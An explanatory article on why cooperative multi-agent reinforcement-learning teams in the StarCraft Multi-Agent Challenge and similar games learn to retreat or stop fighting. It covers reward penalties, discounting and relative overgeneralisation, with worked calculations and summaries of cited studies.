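# Why cooperative reinforcement-learning teams avoid risk and abandon the fight when the team reward is weak

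## What does it look like when a trained team stops fighting?

Cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error to carry out a task together. Each agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Usually, all agents receive the same number after every time step, called the shared team reward, and training changes the agents so that the team collects more of it.

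Sometimes the agents learn to stay alive rather than to win. After early losses, the survivors abandon the fight and keep out of the enemy's reach or sight until time runs out. The evidence of this behaviour comes mostly from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles built on the computer game StarCraft II.

### One lost battle

In the SMAC map 6h_vs_8z, six Hydralisks, which shoot from a distance, fight eight Zealots, which attack at close range. The learning team controls the Hydralisks, with one agent for each. In *Adaptive Episode Length Adjustment for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yoo, Shin and colleagues (2025) trained such a team with QMIX, a widely used algorithm, and published snapshots of its play at the end of training.

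One Hydralisk walks away from the other five, and no Zealot follows it. The five fight all the Zealots and die, and by step 38 a single Hydralisk remains, away from the enemy. It cannot beat the remaining Zealots by itself, so Yoo and colleagues class every later state as a dead end, meaning that no policy can still win from it. SMAC's settings allow 150 steps for a battle on this map, which leaves up to 112 steps in which nothing can change the result. If the survivor keeps its distance, there are no shots, damage or reward in those steps, and the battle counts as a defeat when they run out.

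In Yoo and colleagues' test episodes, QMIX tended to settle on policies with longer episodes, and they connect the extra length with dead ends. This suggests that the survivor hides until the end, though they do not say so. They also do not blame the reward. Leaving the group can be part of a good plan on this map. In the winning games of their own improved method, a few Hydralisks lure some Zealots away, the rest of the team kills the Zealots that stayed, and everyone then deals with the lured ones. On their reading, the QMIX team had learned only half of this plan, because its Hydralisk left the group but no Zealots followed.

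So watching a unit move away from a battle reveals very little about why it moved. Yoo and colleagues also don't report how often such endings occur. The frequency can't be worked out from the standard SMAC score, the win rate, because it counts a loss whether the whole team dies or one unit survives in a corner.

### Agents, returns and a single team reward

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it has observed and done so far. Researchers usually write a team task down as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019), in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, the paper that introduced SMAC, list its parts. There is a true state of the world (every unit's position and health, say). At each step every agent picks an action, and the actions together with the state fix the probabilities of the next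 state. An observation function determines what each agent gets to see. One reward function serves the whole team, and a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agents' aim is to find policies that together make the expected return as large as possible, where the return from step t is

Rₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

and r is the team reward at each step. Samvelyan and colleagues trained with γ = 0.99. A reward 100 steps away then counts for 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of its face value.

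"Partially observable" means that no agent sees the whole state. This matters less during training, which happens in a simulator where the learning algorithm can use the full state. After training, each agent has to act on its own observations alone. Researchers call this arrangement centralised training with decentralised execution. QMIX, for example, learns a value for the team's joint action by combining one value per agent, and each agent later chooses its actions using only its own value.

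Because the team shares a single reward, a Hydralisk that lands a killing shot receives the same reward at that step as one on the far side of the map. The reward alone doesn't identify which of them earned it, and working that out is called the credit assignment problem.

### The rules of SMAC

Each SMAC map pits a team of learning agents against an army controlled by StarCraft II's built-in, hand-written AI. An agent sees other units only within 9 distance units and can attack only within 6, so it has to move before it can fire at most of what it sees. *SMAClite* (Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023), a lightweight open-source re-creation of SMAC, gives the map size as 32 by 32. A circle of radius 9 covers about a quarter of that area, so the two sides have plenty of room to lose sight of each other.

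A living agent can move north, south, east or west, attack a particular enemy in range (medical units heal an ally instead), or stop. A dead one can do nothing. In the ordinary game, an idle unit that comes under attack shoots back without orders. Samvelyan and colleagues switched this off for the learning side so that the agents would have to discover tactics themselves. The *SMAC* project page from WhiRL, the research group behind the benchmark, likewise describes special units that never start an attack on their own. Because a SMAC unit attacks only when its policy picks an attack, caution isn't needed to explain why a unit stands by while its teammates die.

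An episode ends when every unit of one army is dead or the map's time limit runs out, and a timeout counts as a defeat for the learning team. The stated goal is to maximize the win rate, the share of episodes in which the team kills every enemy in time.

The agents do not train on the win rate, though. They train on a reward that arrives during the battle, and Michalski and colleagues set out SMAC's default version in full. In each step the team earns one point for every point of health or shield it removes from an enemy, 10 points for each enemy it kills and 200 points for winning. The environment then rescales the total:

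reward = 20 × (damage dealt + 10 × kills + 200 if the team wins) ÷ (all enemy health and shields + 10 × number of enemies + 200)

A perfect battle thus yields a total reward of about 20. The total can be somewhat higher because some enemy units regain health or shields, which the team can then remove again.

Suppose a team faces eight enemies with 150 points of health and shields each. The divisor is 1,200 for damage, 80 for kills and 200 for victory, or 1,480 in total. Damage therefore accounts for 16.2 of the 20 available points, kills for 1.1 and victory for 2.7. A team that removes 900 points of health and shields, kills four enemies and then loses still collects 12.7, well over half the maximum. Samvelyan and colleagues saw something like this on the map corridor, where six Zealots face 24 Zerglings and need to block a narrow passage before they fight. None of the algorithms they tried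 found the passage reliably. The teams stayed in what the researchers call a local optimum, damaging enemies for reward where they stood, and QMIX's median win rate on the map was zero.

The default reward formula subtracts nothing for the team's own losses. Samvelyan and colleagues also describe optional negative terms for damage received, dead allies and defeat. Penalties for losing allies considerably change how retreating compares with fighting. Under the default, a surviving unit that hides receives zero reward per step, the same as a dead one.

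### Why one hidden survivor keeps the episode open

The learning team's army is not defeated as long as one of its units is alive. The enemy army is also alive, so neither side has won, and SMAC has no rule that ends a battle because nobody is fighting. The episode continues until the armies fight again and one is eliminated, or until it reaches the time limit.

A team that stops fighting may never meet the enemy. The game AI orders its units to attack at the start of each episode, but Samvelyan and colleagues do not describe a search for stragglers afterwards. In SMAClite's script, enemy units march towards a set location, attack whatever they meet on the way, and guard the location once they arrive. Michalski and colleagues wrote this script partly by trial and error, without access to StarCraft II's closed code, so it is weak evidence about SMAC itself. Still, it is consistent with the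 snapshots from 6h_vs_8z, in which the Zealots let the lone Hydralisk go.

The survivor has almost no information about its teammates. SMAC fills an agent's observation with the same zeros for a dead unit as for one out of sight, so a Hydralisk in an empty corner cannot tell from its current observation whether its five teammates are dead or fighting well ten map units away. Most SMAC agents remember earlier observations, which could in principle help a unit that saw its neighbours die, but a unit that left early saw fewer of those deaths.

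### Three ways for a team reward to be weak

A learning algorithm uses differences in reward between actions to improve a policy. This signal is weak when the team reward is rare or small, or when its noise is large compared with the effect of one agent's action.

The easiest weakness to see is a reward that rarely comes. SMAC offers a sparse option in which the team receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between. A team that has never won gets the same −1 whether it nearly won or stood still, so it cannot learn that nearly winning was better. Long delays cause a similar problem even with the default reward. On the maps 3s_vs_3z, 3s_vs_4z and 3s_vs_5z, three Stalkers must alternate between retreating and shooting while three, four or five Zealots chase them. QMIX's median win rate in the 2019 experiments was 100%, 95% and 31% respectively. Samvelyan and colleagues suspect that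 the longer episodes on the last map made it harder to connect an action with its eventual result. But five enemies are also harder to beat than four, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

A signal is small when a useful action barely changes the team reward. SMAC's rescaling has this effect on large maps because it keeps the maximum reward near 20 regardless of the enemy army's size, so each point of damage adds less to the reward when there are more enemies. In the worked case above, a hit for 10 points adds 0.14 to the team reward, but the same hit would add 0.07 if the enemy army were twice as large.

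For each agent, its teammates' contributions add noise to the team reward. On the map 27m_vs_30m, the reward at each step adds up the damage done by as many as 27 Marines. If each Marine's contribution varies independently from step to step with standard deviation σ, the other 26 together have a standard deviation of σ√26, about five times that of any one Marine. An agent that made a good choice can easily see the team reward fall because several teammates missed their chance in the same step. Real teammates are not independent (good ones concentrate their fire on one target), so five is only a rough figure, but judging one agent's choices from the team reward gets harder as the team grows.

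These conditions can also change within an episode. During the fighting on 6h_vs_8z, the default reward arrives often and depends on what the agents do. Once five Hydralisks are dead and the sixth is out of range, every movement the survivor can make earns zero until it meets an enemy again, so during that time the default reward gives it no more guidance than the sparse one would.

### SMAC since 2019

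Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy (2026) report in *MARL-BattleGrounds* that the best published win rates on most popular SMAC maps were close to 100% by 2021. Yoo and colleagues filmed a team trained with the standard QMIX algorithm on 6h_vs_8z, one of the hardest maps, where its win rate was near zero. That team's behavior therefore should not be taken as typical of the strongest methods.

High scores on SMAC also proved less than people had assumed. In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained policies that received only the time step and the agent's identity, with no view of any ally or enemy. On several maps, including 2s3z and 3s5z, these blind policies did as well as normal ones. The starting positions never varied, so a team could win by repeating a fixed sequence of moves. The blind policies failed completely on only four maps, including 6h_vs_8z. SMACv2 draws new team compositions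 and starting positions for each episode, and it has an optional mode in which only the first agent to spot an enemy is sure to see it.

Other successors set longer or richer tasks. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenges Plus* (2022) added missions with several stages, on which most of the 11 algorithms tested failed to learn adequately even with much more training. Researchers still use the original, though. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats SMAC as a standard testbed, with the same sight range and ending rule. *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a harder set of SMAC maps with the same three reward components for damage, kills and victory.

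Two benchmarks from 2026 change how much a team gains by hiding. *HLSMAC* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses maps of almost 80 by 80, roughly six times the area of SMAC's, and killing every enemy is no longer the only way to win. Some scenarios require units to survive for a set period, so a team that keeps out of reach may be doing its job. In MARL-BattleGrounds, two teams race to 20 points, and a game still undecided after 300 steps is a draw. Hawili and colleagues chose that rule so that a team cannot take the lead and then hide. A team that is behind could still improve its result by running down the clock, if the other side let it, because a draw is worth 0 and a loss −1.

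## When does retreating earn more reward than fighting?

Unlike MARL-BattleGrounds, SMAC has no draws for a losing team to play for, but some versions of its reward also give the team a reason to avoid the enemy, because they subtract points for the team's own losses. If the penalty is large enough, retreating earns the whole team the most reward, and better training would only make the team retreat more reliably.

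### The last Marine

Suppose one Marine with 45 hit points remains in a SMAC battle. If it attacks, it will deal 20 points of damage on average and then die without killing anyone. If it hides, nothing more happens until the time limit. These amounts are in SMAC's raw units. The environment later divides every reward by the same positive number, which can't change which option earns more.

Under the default reward, the Marine should attack, because hiding until the end can't earn more. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirms that this reward gives points only for damage, kills (10 points each) and victory (200). The team loses the battle either way, but attacking earns 20 and hiding earns 0. If the Marine would die before it could fire a shot, both earn 0.

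Regenerating shields are a partial exception. A team could retreat, let the enemy's shields recharge and then earn points for damaging them again. But it has to return to the fight to earn those points, so this rewards only a temporary retreat.

The ally-loss penalty, p, changes the answer. *UneVEn* (2020), a paper about exploration in multi-agent learning, uses a version of SMAC that also subtracts reward when an allied unit takes damage or dies. Setting p = 1 gives allied and enemy lives equal weight, so each lost hit point costs 1 point and each death costs 10. SMAC's standard value, once a researcher has switched the penalty on, is p = 0.5, which halves those costs. Since the attacking Marine loses all its hit points and its life,

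reward for fighting = 20 − 45p − 10p = 20 − 55p

With p = 0.5 this comes to 20 − 22.5 − 5 = −7.5, and with p = 1 to −35, while hiding still earns 0. The two options break even at p = 20/55, or about 0.36. The standard value is higher than that, so turning the penalty on at its standard strength makes hiding the better choice for this Marine.

So far the Marine has had no chance of winning. If its attack wins with probability q, the victory bonus adds 200q to the value of fighting.

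| Ally-loss penalty p | Fighting, with no chance of winning | Hiding | Fighting pays if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | 0 | 0% (it always pays) |
| 0.5 | −7.5 | 0 | 3.75% |
| 1 | −35 | 0 | 17.5% |

These thresholds are slightly too high because they account for only the bonus. A Marine that wins also deals more damage, kills its opponents and keeps some of its health.

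Below the thresholds, maximizing the reward lowers the win rate. With p = 1 and a 15% chance of winning, fighting has an expected reward of −35 + 30 = −5, so the Marine earns more by hiding, even though hiding guarantees defeat. A learner that perfectly maximized this reward would win less often than a cruder one that always attacked.

The calculation also assumes that the Marine gets away. Suppose instead that the enemy catches it with probability c and kills it before it can shoot back. Running then reduces the reward by 55p × c on average. With p = 0.5, running beats a hopeless fight as long as c is below 27%. With p = 1, the limit rises to 64%, so running can be the better choice even when the Marine is caught more than half the time.

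However, *UneVEn* reports that Son and colleagues showed in 2020 that the penalty improved performance. A team that loses no reward when its units die has less reason to protect them, and on many maps it needs those units to win.

A reward can favour retreat even without an explicit penalty for dying. In the dense-reward tasks of *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an agent on a SMAC map receives +1 when it damages an enemy, −1 when its own health falls and +200 when the team has beaten every enemy. If each hit counts once, a unit that lands four hits and takes eight before it dies ends up with −4. A 2% chance of victory offsets that loss, so the incentive to hide is much weaker than with p = 1, but it remains for a unit in a hopeless position.

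### Attacking first and hiding later

The same comparison works for a team of any size. Let D be the damage that the team expects to deal by attacking, K the kills, q the chance of winning, L the health it expects to lose and M the number of its own units that it expects to die. If hiding is safe and earns nothing, attacking pays when

D + 10K + 200q > p × (L + 10M)

Suppose five Marines attack six, as on SMAC's map 5m_vs_6m, again with 45 hit points each. They deal 150 points of damage and kill three enemies before all five die. The attack earns 150 + 30 = 180 points, and the losses subtract 275p. With p = 0.5 the team nets 42.5 points, so it should attack even if it can't win. With p = 1 it nets −95 points, and hiding from the first step is better unless the chance of winning exceeds about 47.5%.

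At p = 0.5, then, the full team gains reward by attacking, while the last Marine loses it. Five Marines that shoot together spread the enemy's fire among them, so each gets more shots in before it dies. The last one takes all the fire itself. As Marines die, the team loses more health for each further point of damage it deals, until attacking loses more reward than it earns. A perfect learner would therefore attack at the start and withdraw its last units once the battle was going badly, which would look like abandoning the fight.

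The size of the penalty therefore affects both whether the team retreats and when. A high p can produce a team that never engages. A moderate p can produce one that fights normally and hides only after taking losses, and because this team still earns a respectable return, someone who looked only at the average return might not notice the problem.

### When only victory pays

The sparse-reward tasks in *Cooperative Exploration for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* give +1 when the team has defeated every enemy and nothing otherwise. If an attack wins with probability q, its expected reward is q, while hiding earns 0. A perfect learner would therefore attack whenever it had any chance of winning.

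In practice the difference can be too small to learn from. If the last Marine wins one battle in a thousand, attacking is worth 0.001 more than hiding. A learner would need about a thousand attacks, on average, to see its first win, and until then both choices return 0. The reward gives the agent no reason to prefer either one, so whether it attacks or hides depends on its starting preferences and on chance during training. It may keep hiding even though attacking earns slightly more on average.

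SMAC's own sparse reward adds −1 for losing, so the best policy for a losing team can depend on how timeouts are scored. If the team also receives −1 when time runs out, fighting is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 to a survivor with chance q of winning, and hiding is worth −1, so fighting is again slightly better. If an implementation gave −1 only when the enemy had destroyed the whole army, hiding would be worth 0, and fighting would be better only if q were above 50%.

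### How discounting rewards delay

So far we have ignored discounting, which makes a reward count for less the later it arrives. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Samvelyan and colleagues used, a point of reward keeps about 61% of its value if it arrives 50 steps later, and about 37% after 100 steps.

Discounting shrinks future penalties as well as future gains, so an agent that can't avoid a loss still does better by delaying it. Suppose the enemy is certain to find the last Marine eventually, and the Marine will fight equally well whenever that happens. With p = 0.5, the fight is worth −7.5 now, −4.5 if it comes 50 steps later and −2.7 if it comes 100 steps later. If the time limit arrives before the enemy does, there is no loss.

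Under the default reward, discounting has the opposite effect. The 20 points the Marine can earn by attacking shrink to 7.3 if it waits 100 steps, so it should attack at once. Discounting makes an agent pursue gains sooner and put off losses, so it doesn't create a preference for hiding by itself.

This effect can be strong under the sparse reward. Suppose the team gets −1 for any defeat, including a timeout, and one unit survives at step 38 of a 150-step battle, like the lone Hydralisk on 6h_vs_8z. Dying now gives −1, but a timeout is 112 steps away, so with γ = 0.99 its discounted value is only −0.32. A fight that ends almost immediately has an expected value of 2q − 1, where q is the chance of winning, so fighting is better than hiding only if q is above 34%. Penalizing timeouts removes the incentive to hide when there is no discounting, but discounting at γ = 0.99 restores much of it.

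A discounted team with a heavy penalty can also reject a good plan because the plan's losses come before its victory. Suppose a Marine can act as a decoy, dying without dealing any damage while its teammates get into a better position. At p = 0.5, its death loses the team 27.5 points. If we weigh that loss against only the 200-point victory bonus, the sacrifice increases expected reward when it raises the chance of victory by more than 13.75 percentage points. If the victory comes 100 steps later, the bonus is worth only 73 points at the moment of sacrifice, and the required increase is almost 38 percentage points. With p = 1, it is about 75 percentage points.

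### Agents that earned reward by avoiding combat

In *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) deliberately corrupted the reward by flipping the sign of the largest 10% of rewards in each training episode. The resulting SMAC teams fled from the enemy and won none of their test battles.

Agents can also learn to avoid combat when nobody has tampered with the reward. In *Multi-Agent Interplay in a Competitive Survival Environment*, Fanti (2023) placed agents with short-range weapons in a simulated room. They could pick up items that restored health and had to stay inside a circular safe zone, which shrank until it vanished. Fanti trained several variants for 10 million steps each, with different rewards and different rules for ending the episode.

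In the mildest variant, two opposing agents each received +1 for every step they survived, and the episode continued until both had died. Killing the other agent carried no reward or penalty. The agents didn't go looking for each other, but they almost always attacked when they met. A second variant with the same items gave a dead agent −1 and ended the episode when only one agent was left alive. Fanti classed this design as more competitive, yet it produced less fighting. The agents kept swinging their weapons when nobody was near and almost stopped when the opponent came within range. There were almost no kills by the end of training.

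The reward explains these "pacifist" agents, as Fanti calls them, well. A kill ended the episode, so the winner lost the +1 it would have received for every further step, and its return was only one point higher than the loser's. Both agents earned more by leaving each other alone. The two variants differ only in the reward for a dead agent and the ending rule, so the comparison is fairly strong evidence that these rules caused the avoidance. However, Fanti judged the agents' tactics by watching them play and didn't measure them systematically.

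Fanti also tried to encourage fights with a bonus of 100 for a kill and a penalty of 100 for dying. The discount factor was 0.99, so +1 on every future step is worth at most 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100, about the same as the kill bonus. In a duel, winning is worth 101 points, including the reward for being alive in that step, and losing is worth −101. An agent that can survive safely for now gains by postponing the duel whenever the duel's expected value is below 100, which is true unless the agent is at least 99.5% sure to win. This assumes that the opponent also waits and that the odds stay the same. Fanti concluded, without this calculation, that the kill reward was too small compared with what an agent could earn by surviving first. The trained agents didn't consistently avoid fighting. Sometimes one killed the other early, and in other episodes they never interacted and earned a high reward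 until the zone closed.

Fanti's team experiments put two agents on each side and gave teammates a shared reward. A team kept earning as long as one member was alive, so losing the other didn't directly reduce its return. In most variants the agents ended up scattered around the map, and Fanti suggests that they had learned to treat the area around any other agent as dangerous. In the first three team variants, returns rose until about 4 million steps and then fell, while the agents spread out and sometimes ignored the safe zone. Scattering was therefore not simply the best way to collect reward, and something in the learning made the policy worse.

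In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games*, Nair and Karim (2026) trained a squad of five computer-controlled characters to fight a single scripted opponent. All five used the same policy, and most of the reward was individual. Each character received up to 0.01 per step for being close to the opponent, 0.001 per step for being alive and 0.5 for a hit, and lost 1 for dying. If the squad won, every surviving character got 5 points, and if the opponent wiped out the squad, every character lost 2.

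In one version of the system, each training episode started with a randomly chosen tactic, such as surrounding the opponent or retreating from it, and the characters earned extra reward for following that tactic. The reward for closeness was 0.01 × (1 − d), where d is the distance to the opponent as a share of its maximum. The reward for retreating increased with distance. Nair and Karim later halved its coefficient to 0.005, which implies that it was originally 0.01 × d. The two rewards then add up to 0.01 at every distance, so the characters no longer had any reason to approach. Nair and Karim also report that the retreat reward could cancel the closeness reward completely.

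This became a serious problem when the opponent was also programmed to run away. Both sides retreated, and the squad collected reward step after step without fighting. At about 1.6 million training steps, the squad's reward collapsed. Nair and Karim attribute the collapse to the mutual retreat, which they say corrupted the learning of the shared policy.

The squad probably collapsed into retreat because small rewards were easy to collect and it hadn't yet mastered a better policy. If retreat had been the best available policy, the squad's total reward should have gone up. At Nair and Karim's discount factor of 0.99, earning 0.011 per step forever is worth 1.1 points, slightly more than two successful hits and far less than the 5 points for victory. A squad that could catch the opponent therefore had good reason to do so, and after Nair and Karim changed the training, theirs beat the evasive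 opponent in 93 of 100 test episodes. But the retreat bonus was available immediately, while a win required five characters to corner a moving target.

The second training run reached 3 million steps without another collapse. It combined the smaller coefficients with a rule that left out the retreat tactic against opponents that retreat, so it is unclear which change mattered. The retreat bonus also doesn't cause every standoff in this game. The baseline squad never received that bonus, but it ran out of time in 60% of its test episodes against an opponent that switched between attacking, hunting and retreating.

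## Why does an agent learn to hold back when the whole team shares one reward?

Teams sometimes hide because retreating earns more reward, but they can also hold back when fighting together would earn them more. Selfishness can't be the reason, because when an agent's caution lowers the shared reward, its own reward falls by the same amount.

An agent estimates what an action is worth from the team rewards that follow it, and those rewards also depend on what its teammates do at the same time. Early in training, the teammates act almost at random, so an attack that would succeed with competent support usually fails, and the agent lowers its estimate of what attacking is worth. Researchers call this relative overgeneralisation. The agent prefers a safe action because the better joint action looks bad when averaged over its teammates' unreliable behaviour.

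### A hunt that takes two

*UneVEn* illustrates the problem with a hunting game small enough to solve by hand. Two agents stand next to a prey that doesn't move. Each can move left, move right or try to catch it. If both try in the same step, the team gains r. If only one tries, the team loses p. Either outcome ends the episode, and if neither tries, the hunt goes on. The penalty p is different from SMAC's ally-loss penalty, although the two have similar effects.

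The best plan is for both agents to catch at once. But consider what one of them learns while its teammate tries to catch with probability π. If the teammate tries, joining in turns a loss of p into a gain of r, an improvement of r + p. If the teammate doesn't try, the agent's own attempt turns zero into a loss of p. On average, trying to catch changes the team reward by

π(r + p) − (1 − π)p

This is negative, and catching looks worse than moving, when

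r < p(1/π − 2)

*UneVEn* adds a constant, c, to the right-hand side. This constant is mainly the reward the agents expect later if they don't catch now. It is close to zero at the start of training, so we can ignore it here, but a positive c makes the problem worse.

| Teammate's probability of catching (π) | Catching looks worse than moving when |
|---|---|
| 1/5 | 3p exceeds r |
| 1/3 | p exceeds r |
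| 3/7 | p exceeds 3r |
| 1/2 | never |

An agent that picks among three actions at random tries to catch with probability π = 1/3. Suppose the reward for catching together is r = 1 and the penalty for a lone attempt is p = 2. Trying to catch then changes the team reward by 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 on average, so each agent learns to move instead, even though catching together would earn 1. At π = 1/2 the penalty cancels out on average, because the agent is as likely to join a teammate who would otherwise try alone as to make a lone attempt itself.

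Both agents learn at the same time, so whichever habit appears first tends to reinforce itself. Many methods explore by taking a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise taking the action the agent currently rates highest. *UneVEn* lowers ε from 1 to 0.05 in its experiments. At ε = 0.05, an agent in the hunt that favours moving would try to catch only about once in 60 steps. At π = 1/60 the condition becomes r < 58p, so a penalty of 2% of r is enough to keep both agents favouring moving. If both had come to favour catching instead, each would do it about 97% of the time, and no penalty could make moving look better.

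### Attacking together or alone

The same thing can happen in a battle. Suppose two Marines together can beat an enemy that would kill either of them alone. A joint attack earns the team 30 points after losses, while a lone attacker deals 20 points of damage and dies, like the last Marine in the earlier calculation.

Under SMAC's default reward, even a lone attack gains 20 points, so attacking looks good whatever the teammate does. A lone attack loses 7.5 points with an ally-loss penalty of 0.5, and 35 points with a penalty of 1. If the teammate attacks a third of the time, a Marine learns to hold back when a lone attack loses more than 30 points, so only the higher penalty stops it. If the teammate attacks only a tenth of the time, a loss above 3.75 points is enough, so the lower penalty stops it too. The lower penalty can therefore keep a team passive if its agents rarely attack to begin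 with.

Unlike the reward that favours retreat, this one favours fighting, since the joint attack earns 30 and hiding earns 0. The reward is sound, but the Marines hold back because they have learned poorly from it.

Cooperation should be easier to learn in SMAC than in the hunt, because a Marine can often see its neighbours, while each hunter chooses without knowing what the other will do. The Marine can therefore learn one value for joining a fight in progress and another for starting one. The averaging does the most harm when an agent has to go first or can't see its teammates.

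Hiding also needs no cooperation. In *A Recipe for Stable Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper about learning from recorded data, one agent chooses between a safe situation with a modest, guaranteed reward and a risky one that gives a larger reward if both agents coordinate. VDN undervalues the risky situation, so the agent takes the safe one. *Certifying cooperation* (2026), which generates tasks for cooperative agents, confirms an earlier finding that agents tend to take the non-cooperative option whenever it remains available. Neither paper is about combat, but a SMAC unit that can walk away always has a non-cooperative option.

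### Why a better model of the team doesn't always help

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) introduced VDN, which estimates the team's expected return as a sum of one value per agent. An agent's choice to catch therefore adds the same amount to the estimate whatever its teammate does. In the hunt, the true effect of that choice is +(r + p) or −p, depending on the teammate, and the sum has to replace both with an average. QMIX is more flexible, but it requires that raising any agent's value never lowers the team's, so it can't fully represent a task in which an agent's best action changes with what the others do.

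*UneVEn* tested VDN and QMIX on a harder hunt, with eight agents and three moving prey on a 10 by 10 grid. The team earned +1 when at least three neighbouring agents captured a prey in the same step, and lost p when only one or two tried. Both methods solved the task with no penalty. VDN also solved it at p = 0.004, but both failed at 0.008 (less than 1% of the reward for a capture), 0.012 and 0.016.

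This is much lower than the two-agent formula suggests, partly because three agents have to coordinate. When three agents surround a prey, one agent's attempt to capture it helps only if both others try, and causes a new penalty only if neither does. Trying therefore looks worse than holding back when p > π²/(1 − 2π). If each agent chooses at random among six actions, this threshold is 1/24, or about 0.042. VDN failed at penalties well below that. In the full task, agents can also attempt a capture when fewer than three are near the prey, and a failed attempt doesn't end the episode, so penalties can add up before the team's first capture.

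QTRAN, QPLEX and WQMIX, newer methods that can represent more complicated team values, also all failed at the three higher penalties. WQMIX, for example, gives more weight to joint actions that look good, but it first has to identify them, and random exploration rarely produces three simultaneous captures.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain such failures with what they call stable points. A joint action is a stable point if a team that prefers it still prefers it after the algorithm refits its values. In the two-agent hunt, catching together is stable, and once exploration has become rare, not catching is stable too. Earlier proofs mostly covered teams that already prefer the best action. Tao and colleagues studied other starting points and found that QPLEX has several stable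 points that are worse than the best action. In some tasks, the best action isn't a stable point of WQMIX, so a team may leave it even after finding it.

Tao and colleagues' remedy is to train the team in rounds. After each round, the algorithm counts only how much each joint action improves on the one the team chose last time, and sets anything worse to zero. The old choice loses its advantage, and bad outcomes near a better choice no longer drag down its average. They report better results than earlier methods on predator-prey tasks and SMAC.

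Another idea is to avoid the averaging by learning a separate value for every joint action. Eight agents with six actions each would have about 1.7 million joint actions in every situation. *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (2026) tested the idea with predators that stored their values in a table. Acting on the best joint action helped on a 5 by 5 grid with faster prey, where the team had tried most of the combinations, but it slowed the predators down on an 8 by 8 grid. Learning values for joint actions doesn't help much if the team has hardly ever tried the good combination.

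### SMAC with and without a penalty for losses

*UneVEn* also ran SMAC battles with the ally-loss penalty p set to 0, 0.5 and 1. Without a penalty, VDN and QMIX can solve nearly all SMAC maps. At p = 0.5, both won almost 100% of battles on the maps in the main comparison, and the paper's own method did equally well but learned slightly more slowly.

At p = 1, VDN, QMIX, QTRAN, WQMIX and QPLEX failed on many maps. Even 8m, an "easy" map on which eight Marines fight eight Marines, became very hard for VDN and QMIX. The method in *UneVEn*, which has a better way of choosing actions, beat them on every map tested, with six random seeds per experiment.

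The reward itself can't explain the failure on 8m, because the best policy there is to fight and win. In the raw units of the earlier calculations, a victory earns 360 points for damage, 80 for kills and 200 for winning. Even if seven of the eight Marines die and the last is badly hurt, the losses at p = 1 subtract less than 430, so a win is worth at least 210 points more than hiding. But a team that deals 180 points of damage, kills three enemies and then loses all its Marines ends up with −230, so a beginner that always loses has good reason to avoid fights.

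*UneVEn* attributes the failures to relative overgeneralisation. This is plausible because changing only the penalty turned success into failure, and a method designed to overcome the problem did better. But early defeats would also discourage a single learner controlling all eight Marines from fighting, so part of the difficulty may come from lack of skill rather than unreliable teammates. The paper also reports only win rates, so we can't tell whether the losing teams hid.

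SMAC's default reward is not quite the same as setting p to 0, according to an appendix to the paper. The default takes the absolute value of each step's points for damage and kills. Those points can be negative when enemy shields recharge, and the absolute value turns them into a positive reward. The version with an explicit penalty keeps the sign, so a recharge subtracts reward even at p = 0.

On maps where the enemy has shields, the default reward can favour hiding, although the earlier calculation gave a hidden survivor nothing. If the surviving enemies have lost 80 points of shields, the team can collect up to 80 points while they recharge, as long as one unit stays alive to keep the episode open. A hopeless attack that deals 20 points of damage would end the episode and forfeit the remaining recharge points. The Zealots on 6h_vs_8z have shields, so if Yoo and colleagues used the default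 reward, this could have given the lone Hydralisk another reason to stay away.

*UneVEn* suggests that the absolute value in the default reward may harm learning, since it can reward a team for letting the enemy recover. On most maps, VDN and QMIX did about equally well with the default reward and with the signed version at p = 0 or 0.5, but on some maps they did better with the signed version. The paper doesn't check whether any team learned to wait for shields to recharge.

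### Practising with easier rewards

If agents hold back because their teammates attack too rarely, one solution is to make the teammates attack more often during training. The *UneVEn* method does this by training the team simultaneously on several versions of the task with the same units and rules but slightly different rewards. Some versions have a lower penalty for failed coordination.

At the start of each episode, the method draws six versions of the reward (three in StarCraft), mostly close to the real one. For each action, the agents learn to predict how many captures, failed attempts and other rewarded events will follow. The algorithm calculates an action's value under any version of the reward by multiplying these predictions by that version's weights and adding the results. The same predictions work for every version, so experience from one episode improves the value estimates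 for all of them.

The agents then use the easier versions to guide some of their exploration. In the more successful variant, each agent acts on whichever version has the highest estimated value. This is usually one the team can already solve, so the agents start to capture prey together. Each agent then sees its teammates join in more often, so coordinated captures begin to look worthwhile under harsher penalties. In the two-agent hunt, raising π from 1/3 to 3/7 triples the penalty the team can tolerate, from r to 3r. During training, the method gradually shifts all decisions to the real reward.

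The method solved the eight-agent hunt at every penalty. When the agents acted only on the real reward, with the rest of the method unchanged, it failed at penalties of 0.012 and 0.016. This is good evidence that the borrowed behaviour was needed at those penalties. Choosing among the versions at random also worked, but results varied more at high penalties because the agents sometimes practised on a version harder than the real task.

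The main drawback is that the algorithm requires a list of the events that count toward the reward and their weights. This is easy to provide in SMAC, where the reward is a short formula, but learning becomes more demanding as the number of events grows.

### The lazy agent

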